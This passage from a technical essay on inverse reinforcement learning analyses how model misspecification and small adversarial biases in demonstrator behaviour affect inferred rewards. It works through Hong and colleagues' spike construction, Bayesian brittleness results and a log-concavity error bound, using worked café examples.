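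An error of this second kind has different consequences from a mistake near indifference. The learner gets the favourite right and the rest wrong, so the harm comes only when the favourite is unavailable. If the coffee runs out, a machine that trusts the inferred reward brings juice to someone who strongly prefers tea. The distance between the rewards can also exceed 0.5. With three options, two rewards that share a favourite can be up to 0.87 apart, and with more options the limit moves towards 1.

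The choice of metric matters a lot. Under squared parameter distance, which Hong and colleagues use, the two rewards of ±0.005 are only 0.0002 apart, while the two on the last line of the table are 200 apart. A learner using that measure would see no problem near indifference and a very large one near determinism.

Compactness shows that a positive $\delta$ exists but gives no idea of its size. In a world with one state we can work it out, because the inverse of the Boltzmann-rational model has a simple formula: take the logarithm of each action's probability, subtract the average, and divide by $\beta$. The result is $c(R)$. An error in the policy can grow at two points on the way to a STARC distance. The logarithm magnifies it by up to $1/p$, where $p$ is the smallest action probability in either policy, and scaling to length 1 magnifies it by up to $1/m$. Together with the factor $\tfrac12$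 in the definition of STARC, this gives

$$d_{\mathcal R}(R_1,R_2)\;\le\;\frac{\|f(R_1)-f(R_2)\|_2}{2\,\beta\,m\,p}.$$

The lower bound on $\|c(R)\|_2$ fixes $m$. With $k$ actions, the upper bound $M$ ensures that $p$ is at least $e^{-\sqrt2\,\beta M}/k$. For three drinks, with $\beta=1$ and $\|c(R)\|_2=1$, each drink has a probability of at least 0.081. A policy error of 0.016 then guarantees a STARC distance of no more than 0.1, which is usable. If $M$ is large enough to admit the last line of the table, $p$ can fall to two in a billion, and no record of behaviour will be accurate enough for the guarantee to help. The permissible error falls in proportion to $m$ but exponentially as $M$ grows, so the upper bound matters more.

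The same method works in larger environments if, in each state, we subtract the log-probability of the most likely action instead of the average. This gives $Q^*(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a')$, which, as a reward, differs from $R$ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. The constant in the bound is then larger and depends on the number of states and actions.

A learner who knows nothing about $m$ and $M$ can often still get a guarantee from the behaviour itself. Suppose he sees shares of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent for coffee, tea and juice, and trusts his model to within 0.01 at the demonstrator's true reward. The model's policy for that reward must then lie within 0.01 of the observed shares. All policies in this range give each drink a probability of at least 0.08, and every reward that produces one of them is within 0.05 of the inferred reward. If he had seen a nearly even split, or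 almost nothing but coffee, he could not have given this guarantee, but he could have seen that from the data. The guarantee holds only if his trust in the model is justified, and in larger worlds a small error in the assumed discount rate or dynamics may change the predicted policy by much more than 0.01.

Skalse and Abate also note a probabilistic version. If a set of rewards has, say, a 95 per cent chance of containing the true one, and the learner picks its answer from that set whenever it can, then $\epsilon$-robustness on the set keeps the error within $\epsilon$ at least 95 per cent of the time. The shell between $m$ and $M$ could serve as such a set wherever people have preferences of moderate strength. Whether they usually do is an empirical question, and many everyday choices look nearly deterministic.

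### The optimality model

As $\beta$ tends to infinity, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator becomes optimal, and in the limit both demonstrators in the last line of the table order coffee every time. A learner who correctly assumes optimality cannot tell them apart, so the model violates condition 2 even without misspecification.

Skalse and Abate prove in their Proposition 4 that this happens in every environment, except one with a single state and two actions. An optimal demonstrator who splits ties evenly can have only finitely many policies. At the counter there are seven, one for each possible set of joint favourites among three drinks. There are infinitely many possible orderings of policies, so two rewards with different orderings must share an optimal policy. Let $E$ be the distance between them. For any $\epsilon$ below $E$, the optimality model is not $\epsilon$-robust to any model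 $g$. In the long version, Skalse and Abate identify the best such $E$ as the largest distance between rewards with the same optimal policy, which at the counter is the 0.87 mentioned above. Two actions are an exception because someone who chooses between coffee and tea can only prefer one, prefer the other or be indifferent, and her optimal policy shows which.

The loophole in Theorem 2 also applies to the optimality model. Its seven policies at the counter lie at least 0.41 apart, so for any smaller $\delta$ the model has no $\delta$-perturbation among its own policies and counts as robust to all of them. A learner should not rely on this robustness, because a single slip in a thousand orders already gives the demonstrator a policy that no reward explains under this model.

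## Small biases placed on the observed actions

When a learner sees the demonstrator's whole policy, a small error in the assumed model can cause a large error in the inferred reward only if the model gives similar policies to distant rewards. A learner with a finite record is also vulnerable to biases placed exactly on the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small bias of this kind can make the inferred reward very different from the true one. This holds for any assumed model, even one that gives very different policies to distant rewards.

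### Spikes around the data

Fix an assumed model $\tilde\pi$, a record of $n$ states and actions, and a tolerance $\epsilon$. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameter that fits the record best under $\tilde\pi$. The theorem promises a true model $\pi^*$ with

$$d^{wc}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi)\le\epsilon$$

whose own best fit to the same record, $\theta^*$, is far from $\tilde\theta$. The record comes first and the demonstrator second, so the proof can tailor her bias to data that already exist.

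To construct such a demonstrator, we choose a $\theta^*$ far from $\tilde\theta$ and let the true model $\pi^*$ match the assumed model $\tilde\pi$ at every other parameter. At $\theta^*$, we multiply the assumed probability density by a large factor $K$ in a narrow interval around each recorded action, then divide by a constant $Z$, slightly above 1, so that the total probability is 1 again. If the assumed density is bounded, and positive at the recorded actions, a large enough $K$ gives those actions a higher density under $\theta^*$ than under any other parameter, so $\theta^*$ becomes the best fit under the true model. The learner's model and data have not changed, so he still infers $\tilde\theta$.

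The spikes must also be cheap in KL divergence. Let $q$ be the probability that an action in a given state lands in one of them. Inside the spikes the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is $\log K-\log Z$, and outside it is $-\log Z$, so the divergence is

$$q\log K-\log Z\;\le\;q\log K.$$

In the worst case all $n$ recorded actions belong to one state. If each spike has width $w$ and the assumed density there is at most $p_{\max}$, then $q\le nKp_{\max}w$, and it is enough to take

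$$w=\frac{\epsilon}{n\,p_{\max}\,K\log K}.$$

For a fixed $K$, the width is of order $\epsilon/n$, as in the published proof. A smaller tolerance or a longer record makes the spikes narrower but never rules them out. The worst-case divergence takes the worst case over states and parameters but averages over actions, and a sufficiently narrow spike has almost no weight in that average.

Hong and colleagues state that the squared error between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ can reach half the squared diameter of the parameter set, where the diameter is the largest distance between two permitted parameters. Their proof supports only a quarter. If two parameters are a distance $D$ apart, then by the triangle inequality at least one of them is $D/2$ or more from $\tilde\theta$, which gives a squared error of at least $D^2/4$. No larger constant holds in general. If the parameters fill the interval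 from 0 to 1 and the learner infers 0.5, no parameter is more than 0.5 away, so the squared error cannot exceed 0.25. This correction is not Hong and colleagues' own, and it does not change the substance of the theorem. The "arbitrarily large errors" mentioned in the abstract are possible only if the parameter set is unbounded; otherwise, the size of the set limits the error.

### One jug of milk

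Hong and colleagues illustrate the construction in a world with one state, where the true density around the observed action is $10^9$ times the assumed density whenever $\theta$ is below 0.001. The example below uses a reward that keeps the arithmetic easy.

A customer at the café counter pours her own milk from a small jug. Her action $a$ is the share of the jug that she pours, and $\theta$ is the share she likes best. Her reward rises in a straight line to 1 at her favourite share and falls in a straight line back to 0 at a full jug:

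$$r(a;\theta)=\begin{cases}a/\theta & \text{if } a\le\theta,\\ (1-a)/(1-\theta) & \text{if } a>\theta.\end{cases}$$

The learner models her as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$, so the assumed density of a pour $a$ is $e^{r(a;\theta)}/(e-1)$. Since the denominator is the same for every $\theta$, the $\theta$ that best fits a single pour is the one that gives that pour the highest reward.

Suppose the record contains one pour, $a=0.99$. (A pour of exactly 1 would make a poor example, because its reward is 0 for every $\theta$ below 1.) The learner infers $\tilde\theta=0.99$, which gives the pour a density of 1.58. For a customer who wants almost no milk, with $\theta$ below 0.001, the density of the same pour is only 0.59.

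If this second customer has a spike at 0.99 with $K=10^9$, her density there is about 590 million. Anyone who knew the true model would conclude from the pour that her $\theta$ is below 0.001. The learner instead concludes that it is 0.99, and his squared error is about 0.98 out of a maximum of 1.

The divergence is 0.01 when the probability $q$ of a pour in the spike satisfies $q\log 10^9-\log Z=0.01$. Since $\log 10^9\approx20.7$ and $\log Z\approx q$, this gives $q\approx0.0005$. The spike is then $8.6\times10^{-13}$ of a jug wide, which for a 100-millilitre jug is about the volume of one red blood cell.

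Such an extreme factor isn't necessary. The second customer's density at 0.99 only has to rise from 0.59 to more than 1.58, and $K=3$ achieves this at the same divergence:

| Factor $K$ | Width of the spike | Chance that a pour lands in it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0135 | 2.3% |
| $10^9$ | $8.6\times10^{-13}$ | 0.05% |

The first row describes a fairly ordinary quirk, in which a customer who dislikes milk nearly empties the jug somewhat more often than the model predicts. With $K=3$, her density at 0.99 is only about a tenth higher than the best competing density, so the observation would barely favour $\theta^*$ even under the right model. With the factor of $10^9$, the true model gives $\theta^*$ a probability of practically 1, but the customer's habit is much stranger.

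### Whether such a demonstrator would produce such a record

The theorem also states that the true demonstrator "likely generates" the record, which is true of densities but misleading about probabilities. The customer's density at 0.99 is enormous, but a pour lands in the spike only about once in 2,000 mornings. The ordinary noise in the model makes her pour more than 0.98 of the jug on about 1.2 per cent of mornings, so the spike accounts for only about one in 24 pours that large. With ten recorded pours, the construction needs ten spikes, which share the same total probability of 0.0005, and the chance that all ten pours land inside them is about $10^{-33}$.

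A single pour is also weak evidence under any model. If the customer's favourite share is 0 and the learner's model is exactly right, the learner's estimate is still more than half a jug too high 38 per cent of the time. The theorem instead concerns the gap between two fits to the same record, which does not shrink as $n$ grows as long as the spikes can be placed on the observed actions.

A real demonstrator's biases are present before anyone records her actions. If the spike stays at 0.99 and she pours for a few thousand mornings, one or two pours land in the spike and the rest spread out as the assumed model predicts. For a favourite share of 0, the parameter with the highest expected log-likelihood under the assumed model is still 0 with either factor in the table, so the spike does not change the estimate that the learner approaches.

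Something similar holds for every small bias, not only for spikes. With a growing, representative record, a fit under a wrong model settles on the parameter $\bar\theta$ whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the true behaviour. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, recall this standard result for Bayesian learners. In a world with one state it follows that

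$$D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\bar\theta)\big)\;\le\;D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\theta^*)\big)\;\le\;\epsilon.$$

By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions with divergence $\epsilon$ assign to any event differ by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. The probabilities under the assumed policies at $\bar\theta$ and $\theta^*$ therefore differ by at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, which is 0.14 for $\epsilon=0.01$. The two parameters can be far apart only if the assumed model is not separating. For the customer who wants no milk, no bias within the tolerance can push the long-run estimate above about 0.36. That is still a large error, though much smaller than 0.99, and only a broad, systematic bias can bring the estimate close to 0.36.

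This is also why Hong and colleagues' theorem doesn't conflict with the guarantee for separating models, which applies to a learner who knows the policy exactly. Their theorem doesn't require the $n$ recorded actions to be typical of the policy.

The construction also needs continuous actions, or at least a very fine record of them. Suppose the café records each pour only in fifty equal steps. A pour in the top step has probability 0.012 for the customer who wants no milk and 0.031 for one who wants the whole jug. To make the first customer the better explanation, a bias of any shape would have to raise 0.012 above 0.031, which requires a divergence of at least 0.011 and so exceeds the tolerance of 0.01. The spike with $K=10^9$ fails even with much finer steps. It adds only 0.0005 to the probability of the step that contains it, which is too little to change the better explanation once the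 steps are wider than about 0.0005. Even with finitely many actions, however, a small bias still misleads a learner about a nearly indifferent demonstrator or about actions that she almost never takes.

Human behaviour does have spikes, such as setting thermostats to whole degrees and driving at exactly the speed limit. But a habit of pouring exactly half the jug on one morning in twenty is an infinitely large bias by the theorem's measure, KL divergence, because it puts positive probability on a single point where the assumed model puts none. The theorem is about extremely high spikes in probability density that account for very few of the actions, and it is hard to think of a psychological mechanism that would produce them.

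Hong and colleagues call the biases in their construction "adversarial" and describe their positive result, a linear bound on the reward error, as arguably more important. The bound assumes strong log-concavity, which rules out a density that rises sharply at one isolated parameter. The negative theorem is useful mainly because it shows that some such assumption is necessary, because a small worst-case policy divergence cannot by itself guarantee a good inference from every possible record.

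### Brittleness in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians had already found the same effect in Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameters. It then weights each parameter value by its likelihood, the probability or density that the value gives to the data, to get the posterior. Owhadi and colleagues asked how far the posterior can move when the likelihood model or the prior changes slightly, and called extreme sensitivity to such changes brittleness.

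The example from Owhadi and colleagues is nearly a mirror image of the jug of milk, because they lower the density at the data for every parameter except the ones they want to win, whereas Hong and colleagues raise it for the one they want to win. The learner is estimating the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and has one observation, at ½. Model $a$ is a family of smooth densities with a parameter $\theta$, which has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Most of the probability lies near 1 when $\theta$ is near 1, and near 0 when $\theta$ is near 0. Model $b$ is the same, except that for every $\theta$ below 0.999 the density falls to a billionth of its value in a tiny gap around ½. The models differ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event) by at most a constant times the width of the gap. Before the observation, both put the mean at about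 ½. Afterwards model $a$ still does, but model $b$ puts it close to 1, because the observation is now far less likely under any $\theta$ below 0.999. Their formula implies that values of at least 0.999 hold 0.1 per cent of the prior probability but about 99.9 per cent of the posterior.

The longer *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) gives the full proof of the general theorem, which applies to any quantity one might estimate. If the observations are precise enough, the posterior estimates under all the models within a distance $\alpha$ of the original, in total variation or in a weaker metric, range at least as widely as the values that the prior allowed before any data. The precision required depends on $\alpha$ but not on the number of observations, so a longer record does not prevent this. The theorem assumes that the probability of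 any small region shrinks to zero with its size, uniformly over the parameters, which does not hold in a world with finitely many outcomes.

A small error in the model makes little difference when inferring from coin tosses, for example. Suppose a bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the others are fair. Someone draws a coin, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that it is the trick coin is 0.91. If the bag actually held 100 coins, the probability would still be 0.91. Owhadi and colleagues accept that inference is robust in such cases, and suggest that coarser models may be safer in a continuous world.

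They also answer two objections that apply equally to Theorem 2. The first is that the worst perturbation depends on the data. They reply that this is always true in Bayesian sensitivity analysis, which holds the data fixed and varies the assumptions, so the objection would rule out the whole method. The reply is fair for a statistician who already has the data and wants to know what other assumptions would have implied. It is weaker in reward inference, where the perturbation is meant to describe a person.

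The other objection is that the worst cases look absurd because they make the observed data almost impossible. Against this they work out what happens when every candidate distribution must give the data roughly the same probability. The learner estimates the probability that an observation exceeds ¾, with a prior that fixes only the average of the mean, at ⅜. Before the data, the highest possible estimate is 0.5. If the probability of each data point may vary by a factor of $\gamma$ up or down from a reference value, the highest possible estimate after $n$ very precise observations is

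$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma^{-2n}}.$$

With a leeway of 10 per cent ($\gamma=1.1$), the estimate is 0.87 after ten observations and 0.99 after 25. With no leeway ($\gamma=1$), the estimate stays at 0.5, but then every candidate explains the data equally well, so nobody can learn anything from the data. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

The calculation shows that brittleness doesn't require factors as large as $10^9$. Many modest distortions are enough if they all act in the same direction. But they do so at every observation only because someone chose them after seeing where the observations fell. A fixed distortion that raises the density in some places must lower it in others, and a representative record includes observations from both.

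Owhadi and colleagues say that robustness can also be measured by letting the data vary at random, instead of taking the worst case at fixed data, and asking whether two learners with slightly different priors usually end up with similar posteriors. *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2014) takes this approach. Its results imply that, as the data grow, inference is robust to changes in the prior that are small in KL divergence, and suggest that it is not robust to changes that are small only in total variation. Suppose one learner's prior excludes the true distribution, and a second learner's prior is the same except that a thousandth of the weight has been moved onto the truth. The two priors differ by at most 0.001 in total variation, but with enough data the second learner finds the true distribution and the first never does. This problem remains even when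 the data are representative, and it affects a learner whose class of demonstrator models leaves out the real one.

### A distance that restores stability

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves what looks like the opposite result: a small change in the likelihood changes the posterior by at most a constant times its size. He holds the data fixed and measures the change in the log-likelihood by its average over the parameters, weighted by the prior. Write $\Phi$ for the negative log-likelihood, shifted so that its smallest value is 0, and $\mu$ for the prior. As long as the altered likelihood never exceeds the best original one, the total variation distance between the two posteriors is at most

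$$\frac1Z\int\big|\Phi(\theta)-\tilde\Phi(\theta)\big|\,\mu(d\theta),\qquad Z=\int e^{-\Phi(\theta)}\,\mu(d\theta).$$

Sprungk explains why this is compatible with brittleness. Write $L(\theta,a)$ for the density that parameter $\theta$ gives to observation $a$. Two ways of measuring the distance between likelihood models are

$$\sup_\theta\int\big|L(\theta,a)-\tilde L(\theta,a)\big|\,da,$$

$$\sup_a\int\big|L(\theta,a)-\tilde L(\theta,a)\big|\,\mu(d\theta).$$

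Owhadi and colleagues use the first kind of distance, which averages over possible observations and so can be small even if the discrepancy is large at the observation that occurred. The second kind takes the worst observation and averages over parameters, and the posterior is stable when this distance is small. The worst-case policy divergence is like the first kind because it takes the supremum over parameters and averages over actions.

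Sprungk's average also gives different results for the two versions of the spike. In the proof of Theorem 2, the spike exists at a single parameter. A continuous prior gives any single parameter probability zero, so the average change is zero and a Bayesian learner's posterior does not change. Only a learner who maximises the likelihood is misled by the spike. In the example with the jug, the spike covers all $\theta$ below 0.001. With a uniform prior, a Bayesian who knew about the spike would put all but about a millionth of the posterior below 0.001 after seeing the pour of 0.99, whereas under the assumed model the posterior would barely differ from the prior. Yet the average change in the log-likelihood is only about 0.02. The altered likelihood exceeds the highest value of the original by a factor of several hundred million, and this factor multiplies the bound, making it too large to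 be informative.

Even where the bound is informative, it weakens as data accumulate, because the constant $Z$ falls. $Z$ is the average likelihood under the prior relative to its maximum, and it shrinks as the likelihood concentrates on a smaller set of parameters. Sprungk shows that the posterior itself does become more sensitive, because with enough data a tiny change in the log-likelihood can move its peak, and the whole posterior moves with it. With more data, a learner's estimate becomes more accurate if the bias was there from the start, but the worst bias that someone could choose after the data are collected does more damage.

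## A linear error bound for smooth models, and how tight it is

A demonstrator's bias causes less error in the inferred reward if it is present before recording begins and the recorded behaviour is representative. In this case, Hong and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the weighted policy divergence, which is the average KL divergence between the true and the assumed policy at the true reward. How useful the bound is depends on the constant. For a noisy choice between two options, the constant can be as low as 8 or in the tens of thousands, according to how strong the demonstrator's preferences are allowed to be.

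### Strong log-concavity

Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one parameter vector fits the record best under the true model (their Assumption 1), and that both the true and the assumed policy are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters (Assumption 2). Fix a state $s$ and an action $a$, and write $h(\theta)$ for the log-probability $\log\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$. The policy $\pi$ is strongly log-concave if there is a constant $c>0$, the same for all states and actions, such that for all parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$

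$$h(\theta')-h(\theta)\;\le\;(\theta'-\theta)\cdot\nabla h(\theta)-\tfrac c2\,\|\theta'-\theta\|_2^2.$$

On a plot of one action's log-probability against the reward parameter, the curve must fall below each of its tangents on both sides, at least as fast as a parabola of curvature $c$.

The published inequality has $\theta-\theta'$ in the gradient term where it should have $\theta'-\theta$. This is a misprint, because no differentiable function satisfies the printed version on an open set of parameters. Taking $\theta'$ close to $\theta$ would force the gradient to be zero at every $\theta$ in the set. The function would then be constant, which the last term rules out. The proof uses the inequality only where the gradient is zero, so the misprint does not affect it.

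Under these assumptions, Theorem 3 of Hong and colleagues gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac2c\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim w^*}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

where the expectation on the left runs over records that the demonstrator might produce. They call the bound linear, and it is linear in the squared error. The error itself can grow as the square root of the divergence. With $c=1$ and a divergence of 0.0001, the squared error is at most 0.0002, which allows an error of 0.014. To cut the permitted error to a tenth, a modeller must cut the divergence to a hundredth.

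This is less discouraging than it sounds, because a small KL divergence is roughly quadratic in the difference between the predicted and true action probabilities. Halving that difference quarters the divergence and halves the permitted error. But an error of 0.014 can still reverse any preference weaker than 0.014. The bound therefore allows a STARC distance of 1 between the true and inferred rewards when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent.

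### A gap in the proof, and a shorter argument

Hong and colleagues apply strong log-concavity to the true model around $\theta^*$ and to the assumed model around $\tilde\theta$, then add the two results. After averaging over records they arrive at

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2\big]\le\frac2c\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s;\theta^*)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta^*)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s;\tilde\theta)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\tilde\theta)}\right].$$

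The average of the first logarithm is the weighted policy divergence. The average of the second can be negative, so it cannot be dropped. The proof drops it by treating it as a KL divergence between the two policies at $\tilde\theta$, which is never negative. That would require actions drawn from $\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\tilde\theta)$, but the demonstrator draws hers from $\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)$.

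The theorem survives for large records, by a shorter argument that is not Hong and colleagues' own. As a representative record grows, the learner in effect minimises the expected loss of the assumed model,

$$\ell(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim w^*}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)}\big[-\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)\big].$$

Suppose that $\ell$ is strongly convex with constant $c$, meaning that it curves upward at a rate of at least $c$ in every direction, and that the set of permitted parameters contains the straight line between any two of its points. At the minimum $\tilde\theta$, the loss cannot slope downward towards any other permitted parameter, so

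$$\frac c2\,\|\theta^*-\tilde\theta\|_2^2\;\le\;\ell(\theta^*)-\ell(\tilde\theta).$$

The loss $\ell(\theta)$ is the average KL divergence from the true policy to $\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta)$, plus the entropy of the true policy, which does not depend on $\theta$. The entropy cancels in the difference. Write $D(\theta)$ for that average divergence, so that $D(\theta^*)$ is the weighted policy divergence. Then

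$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac2c\,\big(D(\theta^*)-D(\tilde\theta)\big)\;\le\;\frac2c\,D(\theta^*).$$

This argument needs much less than Assumption 2. The true policy may depend on the reward in any way, even with narrow spikes, because the argument uses only the policy's behaviour at $\theta^*$. The assumed model needs curvature only on average over the states the demonstrator visits and the actions she takes.

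The middle expression is also slightly stronger than the published bound. The term $D(\tilde\theta)$ is the misfit that remains at the best parameter, and a learner with enough data can estimate it. If he assumes that his model's divergence at the true reward is at most 0.01 and finds a remaining misfit of 0.006, he can use the difference, 0.004, in the bound. A remaining misfit of 0.02 would show that his assumption was wrong.

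A finite record adds an error that the theorem does not cover. Hong and colleagues define $\theta^*$ as the parameter that fits the record best under the true model, and in a short record this rarely matches what the demonstrator wants. If the assumed model is exactly right, the bound is zero, but a learner who watches the commuter for 100 mornings, with a true margin of 1 between her two routes, still gets an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.23.

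*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) bounds this sampling error for maximal causal entropy models whose reward is linear in the parameters. The bound holds even when the model is wrong. Once the number $n$ of recorded trajectories is large enough, the squared distance between the estimate and the one that infinite data would give, with each direction weighted by the curvature of the loss, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The error from the wrong model does not shrink with $n$. When the commuter is a maximal causal entropy demonstrator but the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, that error is 0.31. The sampling error falls below it after about 60 mornings, and from then on a better model helps more than further data.

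### Demonstrators who meet the bound

No bound of this form can have a smaller constant than $2/c$. To see this, let the true policy be the assumed model at slightly shifted parameters,

$$\pi^*(a\mid s;\theta)=\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta+\eta).$$

With enough data, the learner infers $\theta^*+\eta$, so the error in the inferred parameter is exactly $\eta$. To leading order, the divergence between two nearby members of a smooth family is half the curvature of the expected loss times the squared shift. If $\eta$ points in the direction of least curvature, this leading term is $\tfrac c2\|\eta\|_2^2$, and multiplying it by $2/c$ gives the squared error, $\|\eta\|_2^2$.

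When actions are normally distributed, the bound equals the actual squared error. Suppose a driver likes to keep a distance $\theta$ from the kerb, and her actual distance scatters around it with standard deviation $\sigma$. The log-density then curves downward at the constant rate $c=1/\sigma^2$. If she misjudges the width of her car and always drives $\eta$ further out than she would like, the divergence is $\eta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and both the bound and the actual squared error are $\eta^2$.

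In the café example, the bound is close to the actual squared error. A customer is indifferent between coffee and tea, but the coffee is nearer, so she chooses as if it were worth 0.1 more. A learner who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$ infers a reward difference of 0.1, so his squared error is 0.0100. The divergence between her true behaviour and the model's prediction is 0.00125. If the learner knows that the reward difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, then $c$ is 0.2475 and the bound is 0.0101.

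This customer also shows that the gap in the published proof is real. Hong and colleagues add two inequalities, which doubles the left side, but they leave out the factor of 2. If they had kept it, and if dropping the second logarithm were justified, they would have proved a bound of $1/c$ times the divergence, or about 0.005. The actual squared error is twice that. The dropped term's average is negative here and almost equal in magnitude to the divergence, so the missing factor and the unjustified step cancel.

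A shift of this kind plausibly describes ordinary mistakes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an imperfect expert the same way, as someone whose behaviour is exactly right for a reward near the true one. This description covers both a person who slightly misunderstands the task and one whose inverse temperature differs from the assumed one. If the learner assumes an inverse temperature of 1 and the truth is 1.1, it infers a difference of 2.2 where the true difference is 2. The squared error of 0.04 is close to what the bound allows, though the learner has every preference in the right order. Some of the error that the bound allows is therefore harmless if only the ranking matters.

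### How the constant grows with the range of rewards

The constant $2/c$ depends heavily on how strong the preferences may be. In a choice between two options with reward difference $\theta$, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta=1$ picks the first with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The log-probabilities of both options curve downward at the same rate, $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at indifference, and it falls towards zero as the choice becomes predictable. If $\theta$ may lie anywhere in $[-B,B]$, the lowest curvature is at the ends of the range, and

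$$\frac2c=2\big(e^{B}+2+e^{-B}\big).$$

| Largest reward difference $B$ | $2/c$ | Divergence that guarantees an error of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 301 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 44,000 | 0.0000002 |

At $B=2$ the bound is informative. Suppose the learner knows that the commuter's margin lies between −2 and 2, and assumes that his Boltzmann-rational model has a divergence of at most 0.0086 at home, which is its actual divergence. The squared error is then at most $19\times0.0086\approx0.16$, and the error at most 0.41. The learner infers a margin of 1.31, so the true margin (which is 1) must be at least 0.9, and the detour must be the better route. In general, the bound guarantees that the learner has the direction of a preference right whenever the inferred difference is larger than the maximum error.

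At $B=10$ the learner would need a more accurate model of the demonstrator's mistakes than psychologists are likely to produce. The large constant reflects a real weakness of the model, so a better proof would not remove it. A demonstrator with a reward difference of 9 picks the worse option about once in 8,100 choices, and one with a difference of 10 about once in 22,000. The divergence between these two choice distributions is only 0.00003, so a bias that small can shift the estimate by a whole unit. Near indifference, the same divergence would shift it by 0.016.

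Ordinary carelessness can produce large errors of this kind. Suppose a customer follows the Boltzmann-rational rule, except that on one visit in a hundred she picks one of the two cups at random. A learner who ignores this habit infers a difference of 1.96 when coffee is worth 2 more to her than tea, but only 5.3 when it is worth 10 more. In the second case she takes the wrong cup on about one visit in 200, over a hundred times more often than the model predicts, and the learner can explain this only by a weaker preference. The divergence is 0.019, and for $B=10$ the bound allows an error of 29, which is useless because no two permitted parameters are more than 20 apart. The real error of 4.7 is also large, though the learner still knows which drink she prefers.

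### Does the curvature condition hold?

Skalse and Abate call strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and complain that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues do offer the intuition that, as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues note that this condition is necessary, but it is far from sufficient. The customer who sometimes grabs a random cup satisfies it, since her probability of ordering coffee always rises with the value of coffee. But that probability never falls below 0.5 per cent, so its logarithm flattens for low values of coffee and curves upward wherever tea is better by more than about 2.6. Published Theorem 3 therefore does not apply to her on any range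 of rewards that extends past that point, but the large-sample argument still applies because it requires no assumption about the true policy's shape.

Assumption 2 also requires curvature in every state. At the café, the commuter chooses between two equally good streets with probability one half each, whatever the margin between her routes. The log-probabilities there are constant in $\theta$, so they have no curvature and the assumption fails. It fails whenever the choice probabilities in some state do not depend on the unknown reward, including any state where the demonstrator is permanently trapped and her actions have no effect. Averaging over states removes this difficulty. The commuter spends a tenth of her discounted time at home, so the average curvature and average divergence are both a tenth of their values at home, and the bound does not change.

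Assumption 2 also requires every state to offer more actions than the reward has parameters. The average curvature of the log-probabilities in one state, weighted by the policy, is the negative of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the behaviour in that state depends on each combination of parameters. With $k$ actions this matrix has rank at most $k-1$, so the assumption fails if the reward has $k$ or more parameters. For a driver who can turn left, turn right or go straight on, it allows at most two parameters, even if her behaviour at a thousand different junctions would easily be enough to infer fifty. With finitely many actions, the set of parameters must also be bounded. Otherwise the probabilities of all the actions would have to approach zero together, which is impossible because they sum to 1.

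Hong and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, in a grid of three by three cells with deterministic moves and no discounting. From the centre cell, moving up is worth $\max(\theta,10-\theta)$. It is the best move for $\theta$ up to 4 and from 6 to 10, but not in between. Those ranges fit a single alternative worth 6, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta=1$ would then move up with the following probabilities:

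| $\theta$ | Value of moving up | Probability of moving up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 98% |
| 4 | 6 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 27% |
| 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 98% |

As $\theta$ rises, moving up becomes less attractive and then more attractive again. Because this violates strong log-concavity, a learner who sees only this one choice, and sees the demonstrator move up 98 per cent of the time, cannot tell $\theta=0$ from $\theta=10$. His squared error can be 100 even with a perfectly correct model. The grid is not unusual, since an action that opens the way to several goals will often be attractive for more than one reason. Hong and colleagues report that many natural biases still gave them models that satisfy the assumption, but their experiments test the relation between policy error and reward error, and good results on that test do not establish strong log-concavity.

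### Linear rewards and maximal causal entropy

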